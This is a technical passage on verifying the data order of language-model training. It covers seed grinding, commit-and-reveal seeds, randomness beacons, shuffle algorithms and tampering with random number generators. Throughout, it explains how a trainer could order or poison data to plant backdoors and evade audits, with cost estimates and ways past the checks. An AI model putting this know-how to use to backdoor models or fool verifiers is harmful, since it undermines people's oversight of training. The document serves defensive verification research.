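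Online data selection causes a similar difficulty. The trainer draws a large pool of candidates at each step and keeps the ones that seem most useful, often judged by their current loss. An ordering attacker does much the same with a different aim. Committing to the pool and the selection rule limits what the trainer can choose, but only someone with the model's weights at that step can confirm that the trainer followed the rule.

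Even when the data order is fixed, skipping batches could give an attacker quite a lot of freedom. When the loss suddenly jumps, trainers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that came just before the jump. An attacker who could skip batches at will would not need to rearrange them. The backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues picked one suitable batch out of 300, and an attacker could do the same by skipping the other 299. Repeating this three to five times, which was enough for most of their models, would use up 900 to 1,500 batches, or about half a percent of the reference run. It is unknown whether this would work with batches of 4,000 sequences, and the pattern of skips would look strange in a log.

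A trainer can limit its freedom to skip batches by committing to a rule before the run. The rule might specify how large a jump in loss justifies a skip, how many batches to leave out, and when to put them back. The verifier can then check each skip against the recorded loss. An attacker who can falsify the recorded loss could still evade the rule. The trainer would also be unable to improvise when something unexpected happens.

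### Committing in rounds

When data arrives in instalments, the trainer can make a new commitment for each one. In Choi and colleagues' version, the trainer freezes each new dataset, derives a new seed and order from it, and trains on it before moving to the next. If the reference run did this once per segment, it would have 250 roots of 32 bytes each, or 8 KB in all.

This works only if each round is large enough that the trainer can't search through the possible orders for a convenient one. In the extreme case, a round contains a single batch, and because the order inside a batch has no effect, the trainer decides everything by choosing the contents. Reinforcement learning comes close to this case when the model generates a batch, learns from it and then generates the next. The commitments would still stop anyone from changing the record afterwards, but they would barely limit what the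 trainer could do at the time.

Rounds also weaken the protection of fixing the data before anyone knows the weights. Whoever assembles round 100 can look at the model from round 99. They can't predict the order within the round if a fair process determines it, but they can choose which examples the round contains, and therefore which examples come late in training. To limit this, a verifier would need the trainer to state each round's size, data sources and closing time in advance.

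### Several stages of training

Most language models go through several training stages, such as pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on example answers, and further training on human preferences. Shuffling usually happens within a stage. Choosing which data goes into which stage can have a larger effect than any shuffle, and committing to each stage separately doesn't cover that choice.

Sanderson and colleagues show how checks on individual stages can mislead, though their attacks alter the data rather than its order. They tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. First they poisoned the fine-tuning stage, which trained the model to refuse such requests. Clean preference training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. But a small amount of poison in the preference data brought it back.

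The results depended on the type of preference training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of these pairs gave the attack a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 examples) raised the rate to 100%. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a separate reward model learns from the pairs and then scores the model's answers. Under PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only 5% of the preference data had little effect. Poisoning both largely succeeded on the larger models, but not on the smallest one.

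An ordering attack might also be spread over several stages, but nobody has tested this. To let a verifier examine the whole run, the trainer can link the commitments. Each stage's commitment would include the root from the previous stage and a hash of the checkpoint it starts from. This would show which stages ran and in what order. The order mattered in experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. When they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the backdoor from fine-tuning mostly disappeared, and the poisoned PPO did not restore it.

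## Committing to a random seed that nobody could choose

A trainer who generates the data schedule from a published seed can still influence the order through seed grinding, which means generating many schedules in private, comparing them, and publishing only the seed of the most useful one. A verifier who checks the published seed will find nothing wrong, because the schedule does follow from it and looks as random as any other.

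### What a trainer can gain by trying seeds

Suppose the trainer wants a few certain sequences to appear in the last 1% of the reference run, so that little training follows to weaken their effect. That 1% contains 2,500 batches, or 10 million sequences. A random order puts any one sequence there with probability 0.01, and m chosen sequences with probability about 0.01ᵐ. A 32-bit seed has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion.

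| Sequences to place (m) | Chance per seed | Suitable seeds among 2³², on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 430,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 4,300 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 43 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.43 |

An average of 0.43 means a 35% chance that at least one seed works for five sequences.

The trainer can find these seeds without training a model, because they only need to know where a few sequences land. Some shuffling methods can compute the position of a single sequence directly. At a million positions per second, one processor core could then try every 32-bit seed in about 72 minutes, because 99% of seeds can be rejected after checking the first sequence. If the method has to shuffle all billion sequences for each seed, and a shuffle takes ten seconds, the search would take almost 1,400 core-years, which a company that trains large models could still afford.

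But each additional sequence that the trainer wants in the last 1% makes a suitable seed a hundred times rarer, and grinding has little effect on where large groups fall. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned sequences, an average seed would put 2.5 of them in the last 1%, and the best of all 2³² seeds would probably put 17 or 18 there. If half of all sequences came from one source, the best seed would raise its share of the last 1% only to about 50.1%. The fairness attack by Ganesh and colleagues needed heavily skewed batches, so grinding could not reproduce it on a run this large. Small batches are easier to skew. In a fine-tuning run with batches of 32, about one seed in 2³² fills the last batch from a single source that supplies half the data, so a trainer who tries every 32-bit seed has a 63% chance of finding one.

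Other goals require some training for every seed. The backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues needs batches whose gradients match a target, and those gradients depend on the current weights. The trainer knows the initial weights, but if one batch in 300 matched well enough, only one seed in 27 million would make the first three batches suitable. Finding such a seed would take about 27 million batch gradients, over 100 times the computation of the reference run. To plant the backdoor later, the trainer would have to train up to that point with each seed.

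Searching for a seed that makes the whole model better or worse takes a full training run per seed and gains little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in the order of their 200 million training tokens. Their final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.007. Five models give only a rough estimate, but if it is right and the losses are normally distributed, the best of 100 seeds would beat the average by about 0.018. Searching for a good fairness score takes less compute, because the score depends so heavily on the data the model saw most recently. Ganesh and colleagues propose using this dependence to study how much fairness varies without repeating whole training runs, and a trainer looking for a flattering score could use the same method.

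Trying several seeds is also normal practice. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists training with several seeds and keeping the model that does best on validation data as a safe use of seeds. A trainer who has tried twenty seeds may therefore have an innocent reason, and a verifier can't tell from the seed alone whether they do.

### Hashing the dataset to get the seed

Choi and colleagues propose deriving the seed from the training data:

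s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash function, ∘ joins strings end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses. This number lets trainers run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. Anyone who has the hashes of the examples and the 32-bit number can recompute the seed.

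Choi and colleagues designed the formula to stop forged training records. A trainer who has used forbidden data might look for a permitted dataset that could have produced the same weights, and give the verifier a false record of training on it. To make the record match the final weights, the forger could pick starting weights close to them, or construct examples whose gradients push the weights in the required direction. The formula makes both difficult because the seed sets the starting weights and doesn't exist until every example is final. A forger could get around this with examples that push almost any model in the same direction, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make them.

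Changing a single bit of one example gives a completely new order. A forger who wants a second dataset with nearly the same order as the first would therefore have to guess and check, which is hopeless for a large dataset. But the same sensitivity helps a trainer who is grinding, because every small change gives another order to try. This trainer needs only four or five sequences to land somewhere in a wide stretch of the run, and a few billion guesses are enough for that.

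Neither enlarging nor removing the 32-bit number would stop the trainer from choosing among seeds. A larger number gives them more choices, and without one they can still vary the data. If 32 of the billion sequences could each end with or without an extra space, the trainer would have 2³² practically identical datasets, each with a different seed. Trying each one takes little computation, because the trainer can list the variable sequences last and rehash only the end of the list. If the seed comes from a Merkle root instead, changing one sequence means recomputing only about 30 hashes.

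In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) sort the data hashes so that listing the same data in a different order has no effect. In their main protocol, the trainer publishes the sorted hashes and then uses public randomness to set the training order. An appendix suggests replacing the public randomness with the Merkle root of the data, assuming that the hash function behaves like a truly random one. The trainer can still try any number of datasets under that assumption, so the substitute allows grinding again.

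A similar problem comes up in *Verifiable shuffle*, a proposal on the Spacemesh blockchain's forum. Miners, the participants who add blocks to the chain, would shuffle each block's transactions using a seed that combines their random values. Someone assembling a block could change the seed by leaving some miners out, but those miners would then vote against the block. A trainer who omits one of a billion sequences faces no such penalty.

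### Freezing the data before drawing the seed

The trainer first freezes the data and publishes a commitment to it. A source outside the trainer's control then produces a random value, and the trainer hashes this value with the commitment to get the seed. Training starts only after this. The trainer can't pick a variant of the data that will get a favourable order, because the data is fixed before the seed is known.

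The commitment has to cover everything that determines the batches, including the batch size, the shuffling program and the numbering of the sequences. The numbering matters most because the shuffle only rearranges numbers. A trainer who knows the seed before numbering the data can work out where each number will land, then assign the numbers to produce any order they like, without having to try many seeds. For the same reason, a conventional seed such as 0 or 42 offers no protection by itself.

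The verifier also has to check how many commitments the trainer has published. Otherwise the trainer could publish 1,000 before the draw, each to a slightly different dataset, and later reveal only the one that got the best order. Allowing only one commitment per run, registered in advance under the trainer's name, would prevent this as long as the trainer can't register under several names.

### Drawing the seed together with the verifier

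The verifier is the simplest outside source. But if the two parties just announced a number each and added them, whoever spoke second could choose the total. In a commit-and-reveal protocol, each party has to settle on a number before seeing the other's. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, use a version with three steps:

1. The trainer picks a random number k and sends the verifier a commitment to it.
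2. The verifier picks a random number r, signs a hash of the commitment and r together, and sends the trainer both r and the signature.
3. The trainer computes the seed s = k ⊕ r, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

The seed is random as long as at least one party picked its number at random. In this version, the trainer keeps k and s secret and later proves that training used the right seed. If secrecy doesn't matter, the trainer can reveal k instead.

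Either way, the trainer learns the seed first. If they don't like it, they can report a lost connection and ask to start again, or refuse to reveal k. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau (2023), in *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* (a different Choi), call this the last-revealer attack and point out that it looks exactly like an honest participant going offline. Each refusal gives the trainer one more draw. Ten draws give a 10% chance of getting one chosen sequence into the last 1% of the run, and a hundred give 63%. If the verifier counts the draws, this attack is far weaker than trying billions of seeds in private. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses a related protocol to draw random noise jointly, and its security definition makes an explicit exception for parties that abort.

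Choi, Manoj and Bonneau describe several remedies. Participants can pay a deposit and lose it if they refuse to reveal, but this also punishes honest failures, and the deposit has to exceed the value of a manipulated result, which nobody knows for a language model. Alternatively, participants can split each number into shares so that a large enough group can reconstruct a withheld one, though the same group could also collude to learn it early. A third option is the timed commitment, which anyone can open without its author's help by running a slow computation, as a16z crypto's *public randomness and randomness beacons* explains. That computation must take longer than the commitment phase, or someone could open the other commitments before choosing their own number.

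With only one trainer and one verifier, it may be enough to agree that a refusal ends the certification. Collusion is harder to deal with, because the two could pick any seed they liked without outsiders knowing. More participants would help, since the seed is random as long as one of them contributes an honest random number.

### Beacons, delay functions and verifiable random functions

With a randomness beacon, the two parties don't need to interact. The trainer names a future beacon value in the commitment, such as the first one after noon on a given date, and the seed is a hash of the commitment and that value. Anyone can check the calculation later.

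Users of a beacon with a single operator, such as the one run by the US standards agency NIST, have to trust that operator. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau describe how a dishonest operator could encrypt a counter with a secret key and publish the results. The values would look random to everyone else, but the operator would know them all in advance. A trainer with the key could grind the dataset before committing to it and would still appear to have followed the timing rule.

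The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs a beacon called drand that splits control over its random values among its members. According to *Random Beacons*, a set of research notes, each value follows automatically once enough members have signed, so no single member can change it or hold it back. A large enough group of colluding members could still compute values early. A trainer can depend less on any one beacon by hashing together values from several. But an operator who publishes last and is free to choose their value could then try many values until the combined hash suits them.

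A verifiable delay function makes last-minute manipulation impractical. Computing it takes a fixed number of steps that must run one after another, so extra computers don't speed it up, but checking the result is quick. In the Unicorn protocol, which Choi, Manoj and Bonneau describe in an updated form, anyone can submit a number during a set window. The hash of all the numbers then goes through a delay function that takes longer to compute than the window lasts. The last person to submit can't work out their number's effect in time, and nobody can withhold the result, since anyone can run the function. The protocol works even if all but one of the participants collude.

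The main uncertainty is how fast an attacker's hardware might be. *Minimal VDF randomness beacon*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, accounts for this by assuming that attackers learn each result earlier in proportion to their speed advantage. If the function takes an hour on ordinary hardware and the attacker is ten times faster, the window for submissions must be shorter than six minutes.

Adding a delay function doesn't stop a trainer from searching for a favourable dataset-derived seed, because the trainer can test many variants of the dataset in parallel. If each variant took an hour to turn into a seed, a trainer with 1,000 machines could still try 720,000 variants in 30 days. About 72 of them would put two chosen sequences in the last 1% of the run, and there is a 51% chance that at least one would put three chosen sequences there.

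A verifiable random function (VRF) uses a secret key to turn a public input into a random-looking value, and produces a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The verifier could publish a public key, receive the trainer's dataset commitment, and return the VRF value for that commitment as the seed. The trainer can't predict the seed, and the verifier can't choose it because each key gives only one valid value per input.

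This works only if the verifier holds the key and chose it before seeing the commitment. A verifier who chose the key afterwards could try many keys. The Algorand blockchain also requires keys to be chosen first in the lottery that selects its participants. A trainer who held the key could privately compute the value for every variant of the dataset, which would be grinding again. The verifier must also answer only one commitment per run.

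### Taking the seed from a blockchain

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a blockchain on which participants earn rewards by training models. The seed is a hash of the previous block and the trainer's identity. Nobody can predict it before that block exists, so a trainer can't submit a task they have already solved and reuse the old training run to collect the reward. Including the identity stops someone else from passing off the finished model as their own.

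The design has some gaps as a source of fair data orders. The formula contains no hash of the dataset, so the protocol has to fix the dataset before the block appears. If trainers could register new identities after that, they could get another seed from each one at almost no cost. Block producers also have some influence over the seed. A Bitcoin miner can withhold a block that leads to an unwelcome seed, but loses the block reward each time. On Ethereum, participants who contribute to the shared random value can skip their turn.

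Zhao and colleagues mainly consider rational trainers who would cheat to save computation. Someone who wants to damage or backdoor a valuable model might accept losing a few block rewards. Passing the block through a delay function would make it harder for them to tell in time which blocks to withhold, but Choi, Manoj and Bonneau caution that nobody has formally analysed the cost of manipulating such sources of randomness.

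### Restarts and discarded runs

A randomly drawn seed offers little protection if the trainer can secretly draw another. Checking the data order that a seed produces takes almost no computation, so a trainer could abandon an unwelcome order before the first batch and blame a technical fault. Abandoning a run later wastes the computation already used, which discourages this but doesn't prevent it. Large runs also fail because of genuine faults, so a verifier can't forbid all restarts.

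Most restarts don't need a new seed. After a crash, the trainer can resume from the last checkpoint with the same schedule. If the learning rate was wrong, the trainer can start again with a better one and keep the original order. The trainer needs a new seed only when the data changes. By then they have seen the old order, so they need to make a new commitment and wait for a new draw.

Each training attempt should use a beacon value that doesn't exist yet when the trainer registers the attempt. If the seeds for all numbered attempts came from one beacon value, the trainer could compute the order for every future attempt as soon as that value was published. If attempt 17 had the best order, they could arrange for the first 16 to fail. The public record should also include abandoned attempts. Five recorded attempts give the trainer a choice of five orders, compared with 4.3 billion for someone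 who can try every 32-bit seed.

The same applies when data arrives in rounds. If the reference run took 30 days and drew a new seed for each of its 250 segments, it would need one about every three hours, which an hourly beacon could supply. A trainer who could repeat any segment with a fresh seed would have a chance to choose between seeds at every segment, so the verifier would have to record repeated segments too.

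### When the seed has to stay secret

A public seed lets anyone check the order, but it can also help an attacker who supplies some of the data. If a trainer used one public seed for every round, someone contributing to round 100 could work out in advance where each numbered slot in that round's data would fall in the training order. This could help the attacker because position sometimes determined whether poisoned data worked in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The trainer can remove this advantage by drawing each round's seed only after that round's data is final.

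Differential privacy creates a more serious conflict. It limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results, a training algorithm F must satisfy

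Pr[F(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The probabilities are over the algorithm's random choices, so the guarantee assumes that an observer doesn't know those choices. The usual method, DP-SGD, draws each batch at random, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum. The calculated guarantee is stronger because an observer can't tell which batches contained a particular person's data. This would strengthen it considerably in the reference run, where a given sequence has only a 4 in a million chance of being in any particular batch.

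Publishing the seed reveals which examples were sampled at each step. If the same seed also generates the noise, anyone who sees the updates can subtract it, and the privacy guarantee no longer holds. A separate, secret seed for the noise would preserve some protection, but the trainer could no longer claim the additional privacy that comes from hidden sampling.

Leaving the seed entirely to the trainer isn't safe either. Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that a trainer could run the algorithm repeatedly and keep the seed with the best accuracy, or pick noise that happens to be small, and still claim the full privacy guarantee. Their two-party protocol prevents this because the verifier also contributes a random number to the seed. The protocol hides the seed from the verifier because revealing it would invalidate the privacy guarantee. The trainer then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which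 reveals only that a statement is true, to show that training followed the seed. Producing the proof took about 100 hours for 225 updates of a simple classifier on features extracted from CIFAR-10. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) lets the trainer choose between public batch selection, which anyone can repeat, and a private mode that hides which examples were in each batch.

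A fair hidden seed doesn't stop a company from manipulating the contents of its training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a company can engineer its training data before committing to it, train exactly as agreed, and still pass an audit with a misleading model. When the company knew the audit data in advance, one such model scored over 99% on it but under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They also attacked certificates of differential privacy and listed Confidential-DPproof among the vulnerable schemes.

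How a program uses the seed also affects privacy. Confidential-DPproof shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches, as most training software does, but the standard privacy calculation assumes that each example has an independent chance of joining each batch. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured the leakage from two variants of shuffling by attacking the trained models. For the variant that formed the batches first and then shuffled only their order, theoretical ε values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 corresponded to measured values of 1.00, 1.86 and 3.06. A trainer could run Confidential-DPproof with a fair, secret seed and still leak far more than the certificate claims.

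## Turning a seed into a shuffle that others can check

A seed that nobody could choose protects the data order only if everyone who starts from it gets the same batches. The trainer gives the seed to a pseudorandom generator. A shuffling algorithm then uses the generator's output to rearrange the sequence numbers, and the data loader cuts the rearranged list into batches. The verifier has to know the exact rule at each step. Some common ways of shuffling large datasets still let someone arrange the order, even though a verifier can reproduce it perfectly.

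Loaders differ in how they draw batches from the shuffled list. One loader in MaxText, a library for training language models, divides a running counter by the number of examples per epoch. The whole-number quotient selects the epoch's shuffle, and the remainder gives the position within it. Each machine reads its own share of the list, so the verifier must also know how many machines there were.

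### The Fisher–Yates shuffle

The standard algorithm is the Fisher–Yates shuffle. It works backwards from the last position in a list to the second, and swaps the item at each position with one from a random position no later than its own. Here it shuffles five items, starting from A B C D E:

| Position | Draw a number from | Number drawn | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 2 | A E C D B |
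| 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 | A E C D B |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 | C E A D B |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | E C A D B |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 possible series of draws, and each produces a different one of the 120 possible orders. Fair draws therefore make every order equally likely. If a programmer mistakenly draws from all five positions each time, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible series. Since 625 is not a multiple of 120, some orders are then more likely than others.

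The software also has to convert the generator's output into a position. The simplest way is to divide by the number of positions and keep the remainder. But a 32-bit output has about 4.29 billion possible values, which don't divide evenly among a billion positions. About 295 million positions would get five values each and the rest would get four, so each position in the first group would be 25% more likely to be chosen. With 64-bit outputs, the difference shrinks to about one part in 18 billion. A verifier who uses a different conversion from the trainer's will get a different order from the same seed.

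*Verifiable shuffle* describes two ways to check a Fisher–Yates shuffle. The verifier can sort the items alphabetically, shuffle them with the published seed and compare the result with the list they received. Or they can undo the swaps in the received list and check that it comes out sorted. Undoing the swaps is easy in that design because each draw is a hash of the seed and the step number, so the verifier can compute the draws in any order. Sorting first gives everyone the same starting list. In the reference run, the trainer's commitment to the numbering fixes the starting list instead, and the verifier needs only 4 GB of memory and perhaps ten seconds to repeat the shuffle.

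### Finding one sequence without shuffling the rest

A keyed permutation computes where a single item goes without building the whole list. One example is the swap-or-not shuffle, which Hoang, Morris and Rogaway (2012), in *An Enciphering Scheme Based on a Card Shuffle*, designed for encrypting things like credit card numbers. For a list of N items, each round works as follows:

1. Derive a number K between 0 and N − 1 from the seed and the round number.
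2. Pair each position X with position K − X, adding N if the result is negative.
3. For each pair, derive one random bit from the seed, the round number and the higher of the two positions. Swap the items if the bit is 1.

eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide to the Ethereum blockchain, gives an example with 100 items and K = 70. Position 45 pairs with 25, and position 82 pairs with 88. Because both members of a pair use the bit for the higher position, they always agree on whether to swap, and no two items end up in the same place. To follow one item, the software needs only that item's position in each round. Running the rounds backwards shows which item ends up in a given slot, which is what a data loader needs to know. Ethereum uses this shuffle to assign the participants who validate blocks to committees, so that a small device can check one committee without shuffling the full list.

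Hoang and colleagues recommend that the number of rounds be at least about six times the base-2 logarithm of N, or 180 for a billion sequences. By their theorem, no test could then distinguish the positions of any 10 million sequences picked in advance from those in a true shuffle with an advantage of more than 10⁻¹⁵. The theorem assumes ideal random bits, but in practice a hash function has to be used instead. With a secret key, the requirement is stricter, because an attacker might learn some positions and try to infer others. Morris's slides, *An enciphering scheme based on a card shuffle*, give 340 rounds for a billion items when the attacker can look up 100 million of them. *Sometimes-Recurse Shuffle* (Morris and Rogaway, 2013) describes a version that remains secure even if the attacker looks up every item.

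A shuffle with too few rounds can produce a biased order that still passes every check against the seed. According to eth2book, auditors of Ethereum's specification found bias in the shuffle that selects block proposers. The bias came from a configuration with 10 rounds and disappeared when the auditors used 90, as the live network does. The machine-learning library TensorFlow has a keyed permutation, *tf.random_index_shuffle*, that defaults to four rounds. It uses a different algorithm, so the round counts aren't comparable, but a trainer should still commit to the round count along with the seed.

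A keyed permutation speeds up checking, but it also speeds up seed grinding. Suppose each round takes two hashes and a processor core computes 5 million short hashes per second. A verifier could then look up all 4,000 sequences in a batch in about 0.3 seconds, compared with ten seconds to shuffle the whole list. A trainer who is grinding gains far more, because a single lookup is enough to reject most seeds, which makes grinding about 140,000 times faster. That's a bad tradeoff unless the trainer couldn't choose the seed, in which case grinding isn't possible.

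### A shuffle that was too simple

In 2025 an open AI project ran into trouble with a poor shuffle, with no attacker involved. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on about 6.4 trillion tokens. Its loader computed the sequence for slot x as

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where a and N have no common factor. This formula gives every sequence exactly one slot and, like other keyed permutations, doesn't require a stored list.

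But consecutive slots always hold sequences a positions apart in the dataset. If a were 1,001 in the reference run, each batch would come from a stretch of about 4 million neighbouring sequences, 0.4% of the dataset. On files sorted by topic or source, the batches would be far from representative. The formula would also make an attack easy, because a trainer who could choose a and b freely could put two chosen sequences into almost any two slots by solving a pair of equations, without searching.

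Late in Marin's run, near step 190,000, the training loss suddenly shifted and didn't return to its earlier level, while the loss on held-out text stayed steady. The team suspected that the batches contained correlated data. They went back to step 160,000 and reran the final stage, this time shuffling the data with a Feistel network, which splits the binary form of a number into two halves and repeatedly scrambles one using the other and a key. The shift did not recur, and *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) credits the new shuffle with fixing the problem completely. The rerun also used different mathematics data, so the better test scores can't all be due to the shuffle.

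This is some of the best available evidence that data order matters at the scale of the reference run, but it concerns the training loss. The held-out loss barely changed, and nobody had chosen the order to cause harm.

### Shuffle buffers and shards

Reading a billion sequences from random places on disk can be slow, so many loaders read the files in order and shuffle only a small part at a time. A shuffle buffer holds a fixed number of examples in memory. The loader picks one at random, sends it to the model, and replaces it with the next example from the file. TensorFlow's *tf.data.experimental.shuffle_and_repeat* works this way, and its documentation recommends a buffer as large as the dataset for perfect shuffling. With three examples and a buffer of two, the third example can never come out first, so only four of the six orders are possible.

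A buffer of 100,000 sequences would take up 1.6 GB in the reference run and hold 25 batches. About 98% of sequences would leave it within 100 batches of entering, so the order of the files would largely determine the order of training. Someone who controlled the file order could put up to 10 million chosen sequences at the end, and nearly all of them would reach the model in the last 1% of the run, whatever the seed. Seed grinding could barely achieve that for five sequences. An attacker could also sort the files by loss, as Shumailov and colleagues did with stored examples in their reshuffling attack. Each batch would then come mostly from a stretch of around 0.04% of the sorted list. Nobody seems to have tested an ordering attack through a buffer, but the buffer would do little to prevent one.

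*Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle* (2022) compared several shuffling methods on clustered data, where similar examples sit next to each other. TensorFlow's shuffle buffer led to higher accuracy than no shuffling but lower accuracy than a full shuffle. When all the negative examples came first in the data, the buffer still tended to supply negatives before positives. Poor shuffling sometimes shows up in the training loss. Modern Descartes' *How to shuffle in TensorFlow* says the loss typically falls while the model overfits to one type of data and jumps when the type changes, though a careful attacker would presumably avoid such a visible pattern.

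Loaders often add a second level of shuffling by reading the shards in random order. OpenNMT, a translation toolkit, does this when the buffer is smaller than the dataset. Shuffling the shards breaks up long stretches of similar data but keeps neighbouring examples within each shard together. Activeloop, which sells data storage for machine learning, gives the example of an unshuffled copy of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Each chunk of the file holds about 140 images, so a buffer filled from a few chunks may contain only a few classes.

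This gives whoever fills the shards a great deal of influence. If the reference run is divided into 10,000 shards of 100,000 sequences, five chosen sequences in the same shard have about a 1 in 100 chance of landing together in the last 1% of the run. Under a uniform shuffle, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion. A trainer could find a seed that puts them there in about a hundred tries, by hand if necessary, and the same seed would move all 100,000 sequences in the shard.

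The verifier can reproduce a seeded buffer or shard shuffle exactly, but a successful check does not show whether the order was fair. To remove the attacker's influence, the trainer can commit to the numbering of the sequences, then draw the seed, shuffle all the sequences with it, and write new shards in that order. *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle* notes that a full shuffle before training is slow and doubles the disk space, which here would mean another 16.4 TB. A keyed permutation avoids the second copy but requires storage that can handle random reads. The paper's method, CorgiPile, reads random blocks into memory and mixes their contents. It matched the accuracy of a full shuffle on the paper's clustered data, but data that happens to be clustered is a much easier test than data that an attacker has arranged.

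### Far more orders than seeds

A billion sequences can be arranged in 1,000,000,000! ways. Writing down one of these orders takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 GB. Ignoring the order inside each batch reduces this to 1.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. A seed of 32, 64 or 256 bits can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The widely used Mersenne Twister generator has an internal state of 19,937 bits, too small to produce every order of a list with more than 2,080 items.

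A generator may also use only part of the seed. PyTorch's *torch.manual_seed* accepts a 64-bit number, but PyTorch's CPU generator uses only the lowest 32 bits to set its starting state. A shuffle with that generator can therefore produce at most 4.3 billion different orders, however long the committed seed is.

A 32-bit seed can produce only 4.3 billion of the possible orders, but this does little harm if the trainer can't choose the seed. Suppose that, before the draw, the trainer searched for a way to number the training sequences so that thirty of the seeds would put five chosen sequences near the end. The probability of drawing one of those thirty seeds would still be less than 1 in 100 million. The missing orders would matter only if the remaining ones were unusually bad for the model, and there is no reason to expect that from a decent generator.

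The length of the seed matters much less than whether someone can steer the output or predict it before committing to the data. A trainer who can choose freely among 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds can do real damage, and so can one who learns a 256-bit seed before committing to the data. A short seed is a more serious problem when it has to stay secret, because an outsider could try every possible seed. A cryptographically secure generator with a 256-bit seed prevents this and adds little computation to a shuffle.

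### How machine-learning libraries generate randomness

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed the random number generators in popular machine-learning libraries. The defaults vary widely:

| Library | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the CPU, Philox on the GPU | Operating system's randomness, but the clock on 32-bit Windows |
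| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system's randomness |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the underlying library | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's own version of Keras | That of TensorFlow | A number from 1 to 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system's randomness |

An attacker who can guess the seed can work out both the batch order and the starting weights. The fixed text in Keras offers no more protection than a conventional seed such as 42. Taking the seed from a clock is only slightly better. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that, in one library for privacy-preserving training, an attacker who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds would have about 10 million seeds to try. A trainer who supplies a fairly drawn seed avoids these defaults but must still record the generator and hardware used, because PyTorch's CPU and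 GPU generators use different algorithms and produce different numbers from the same seed.

Attackers could also tamper with the generator's code. Prabhu and colleagues distinguish attacks on the source of the seed, on the libraries that a framework depends on, and on the framework itself. Attacking the framework gives the most power but is easier to spot. They found that the libraries' tests mostly check whether a given seed produces the expected output, and that none of the libraries reported results from a standard set of statistical tests.

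### RNGGUARD

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGUARD, a tool to protect these generators. Before training, it scans a library's source code for functions that depend, directly or indirectly, on a short list of basic random functions. For PyTorch, the list includes `torch.randperm`, which produces shuffled lists of numbers. When the training script imports RNGGUARD before any other library, the tool replaces the basic functions in memory with its own versions, without changing the library's files.

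At runtime the tool has two modes. Static mode enforces fixed rules, such as supplying a generator seeded by the operating system when a function call doesn't name one. Dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on samples of 100 values, and issues a warning when a fair generator would produce such an uneven sample less than 1% of the time. One in a hundred samples from a fair generator will therefore trigger a false warning, so a long run would produce many of them.

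The measurements come from a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with one epoch of training:

| Setting | No protection | Static mode | Dynamic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling 1,000 numbers | 0.010 ms | 0.017 ms | 0.506 ms |
| Ordinary training | 15 s | 22 s | 132 s |
| Training with differential privacy | 55 s | about 64 s | 571 s |

Running the tests alongside training cut the 571 seconds to 374, and testing only every tenth series of random numbers cut it to 108. Preparing batches took up to 98% of ordinary training time, so these percentages would probably be much smaller for a large language model, where computing updates takes most of the time.

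The overhead figures include data shuffling, but the one tampering test does not. In that test, Prabhu and colleagues altered the function that sets a network's starting weights so that it drew from the wrong distribution, and RNGGUARD detected the change. The dynamic tests might well miss an altered shuffle, because they check how often values occur, and every order of a complete list contains each number exactly once. Testing 100 numbers at a time would probably catch a list that was still sorted, but not an order that looked evenly spread while grouping examples by label, since the tests check only the numbers and not the examples they refer to. RNGGUARD also cannot detect the attacks by Shumailov and colleagues, which leave the generator alone and swap the batches afterwards.

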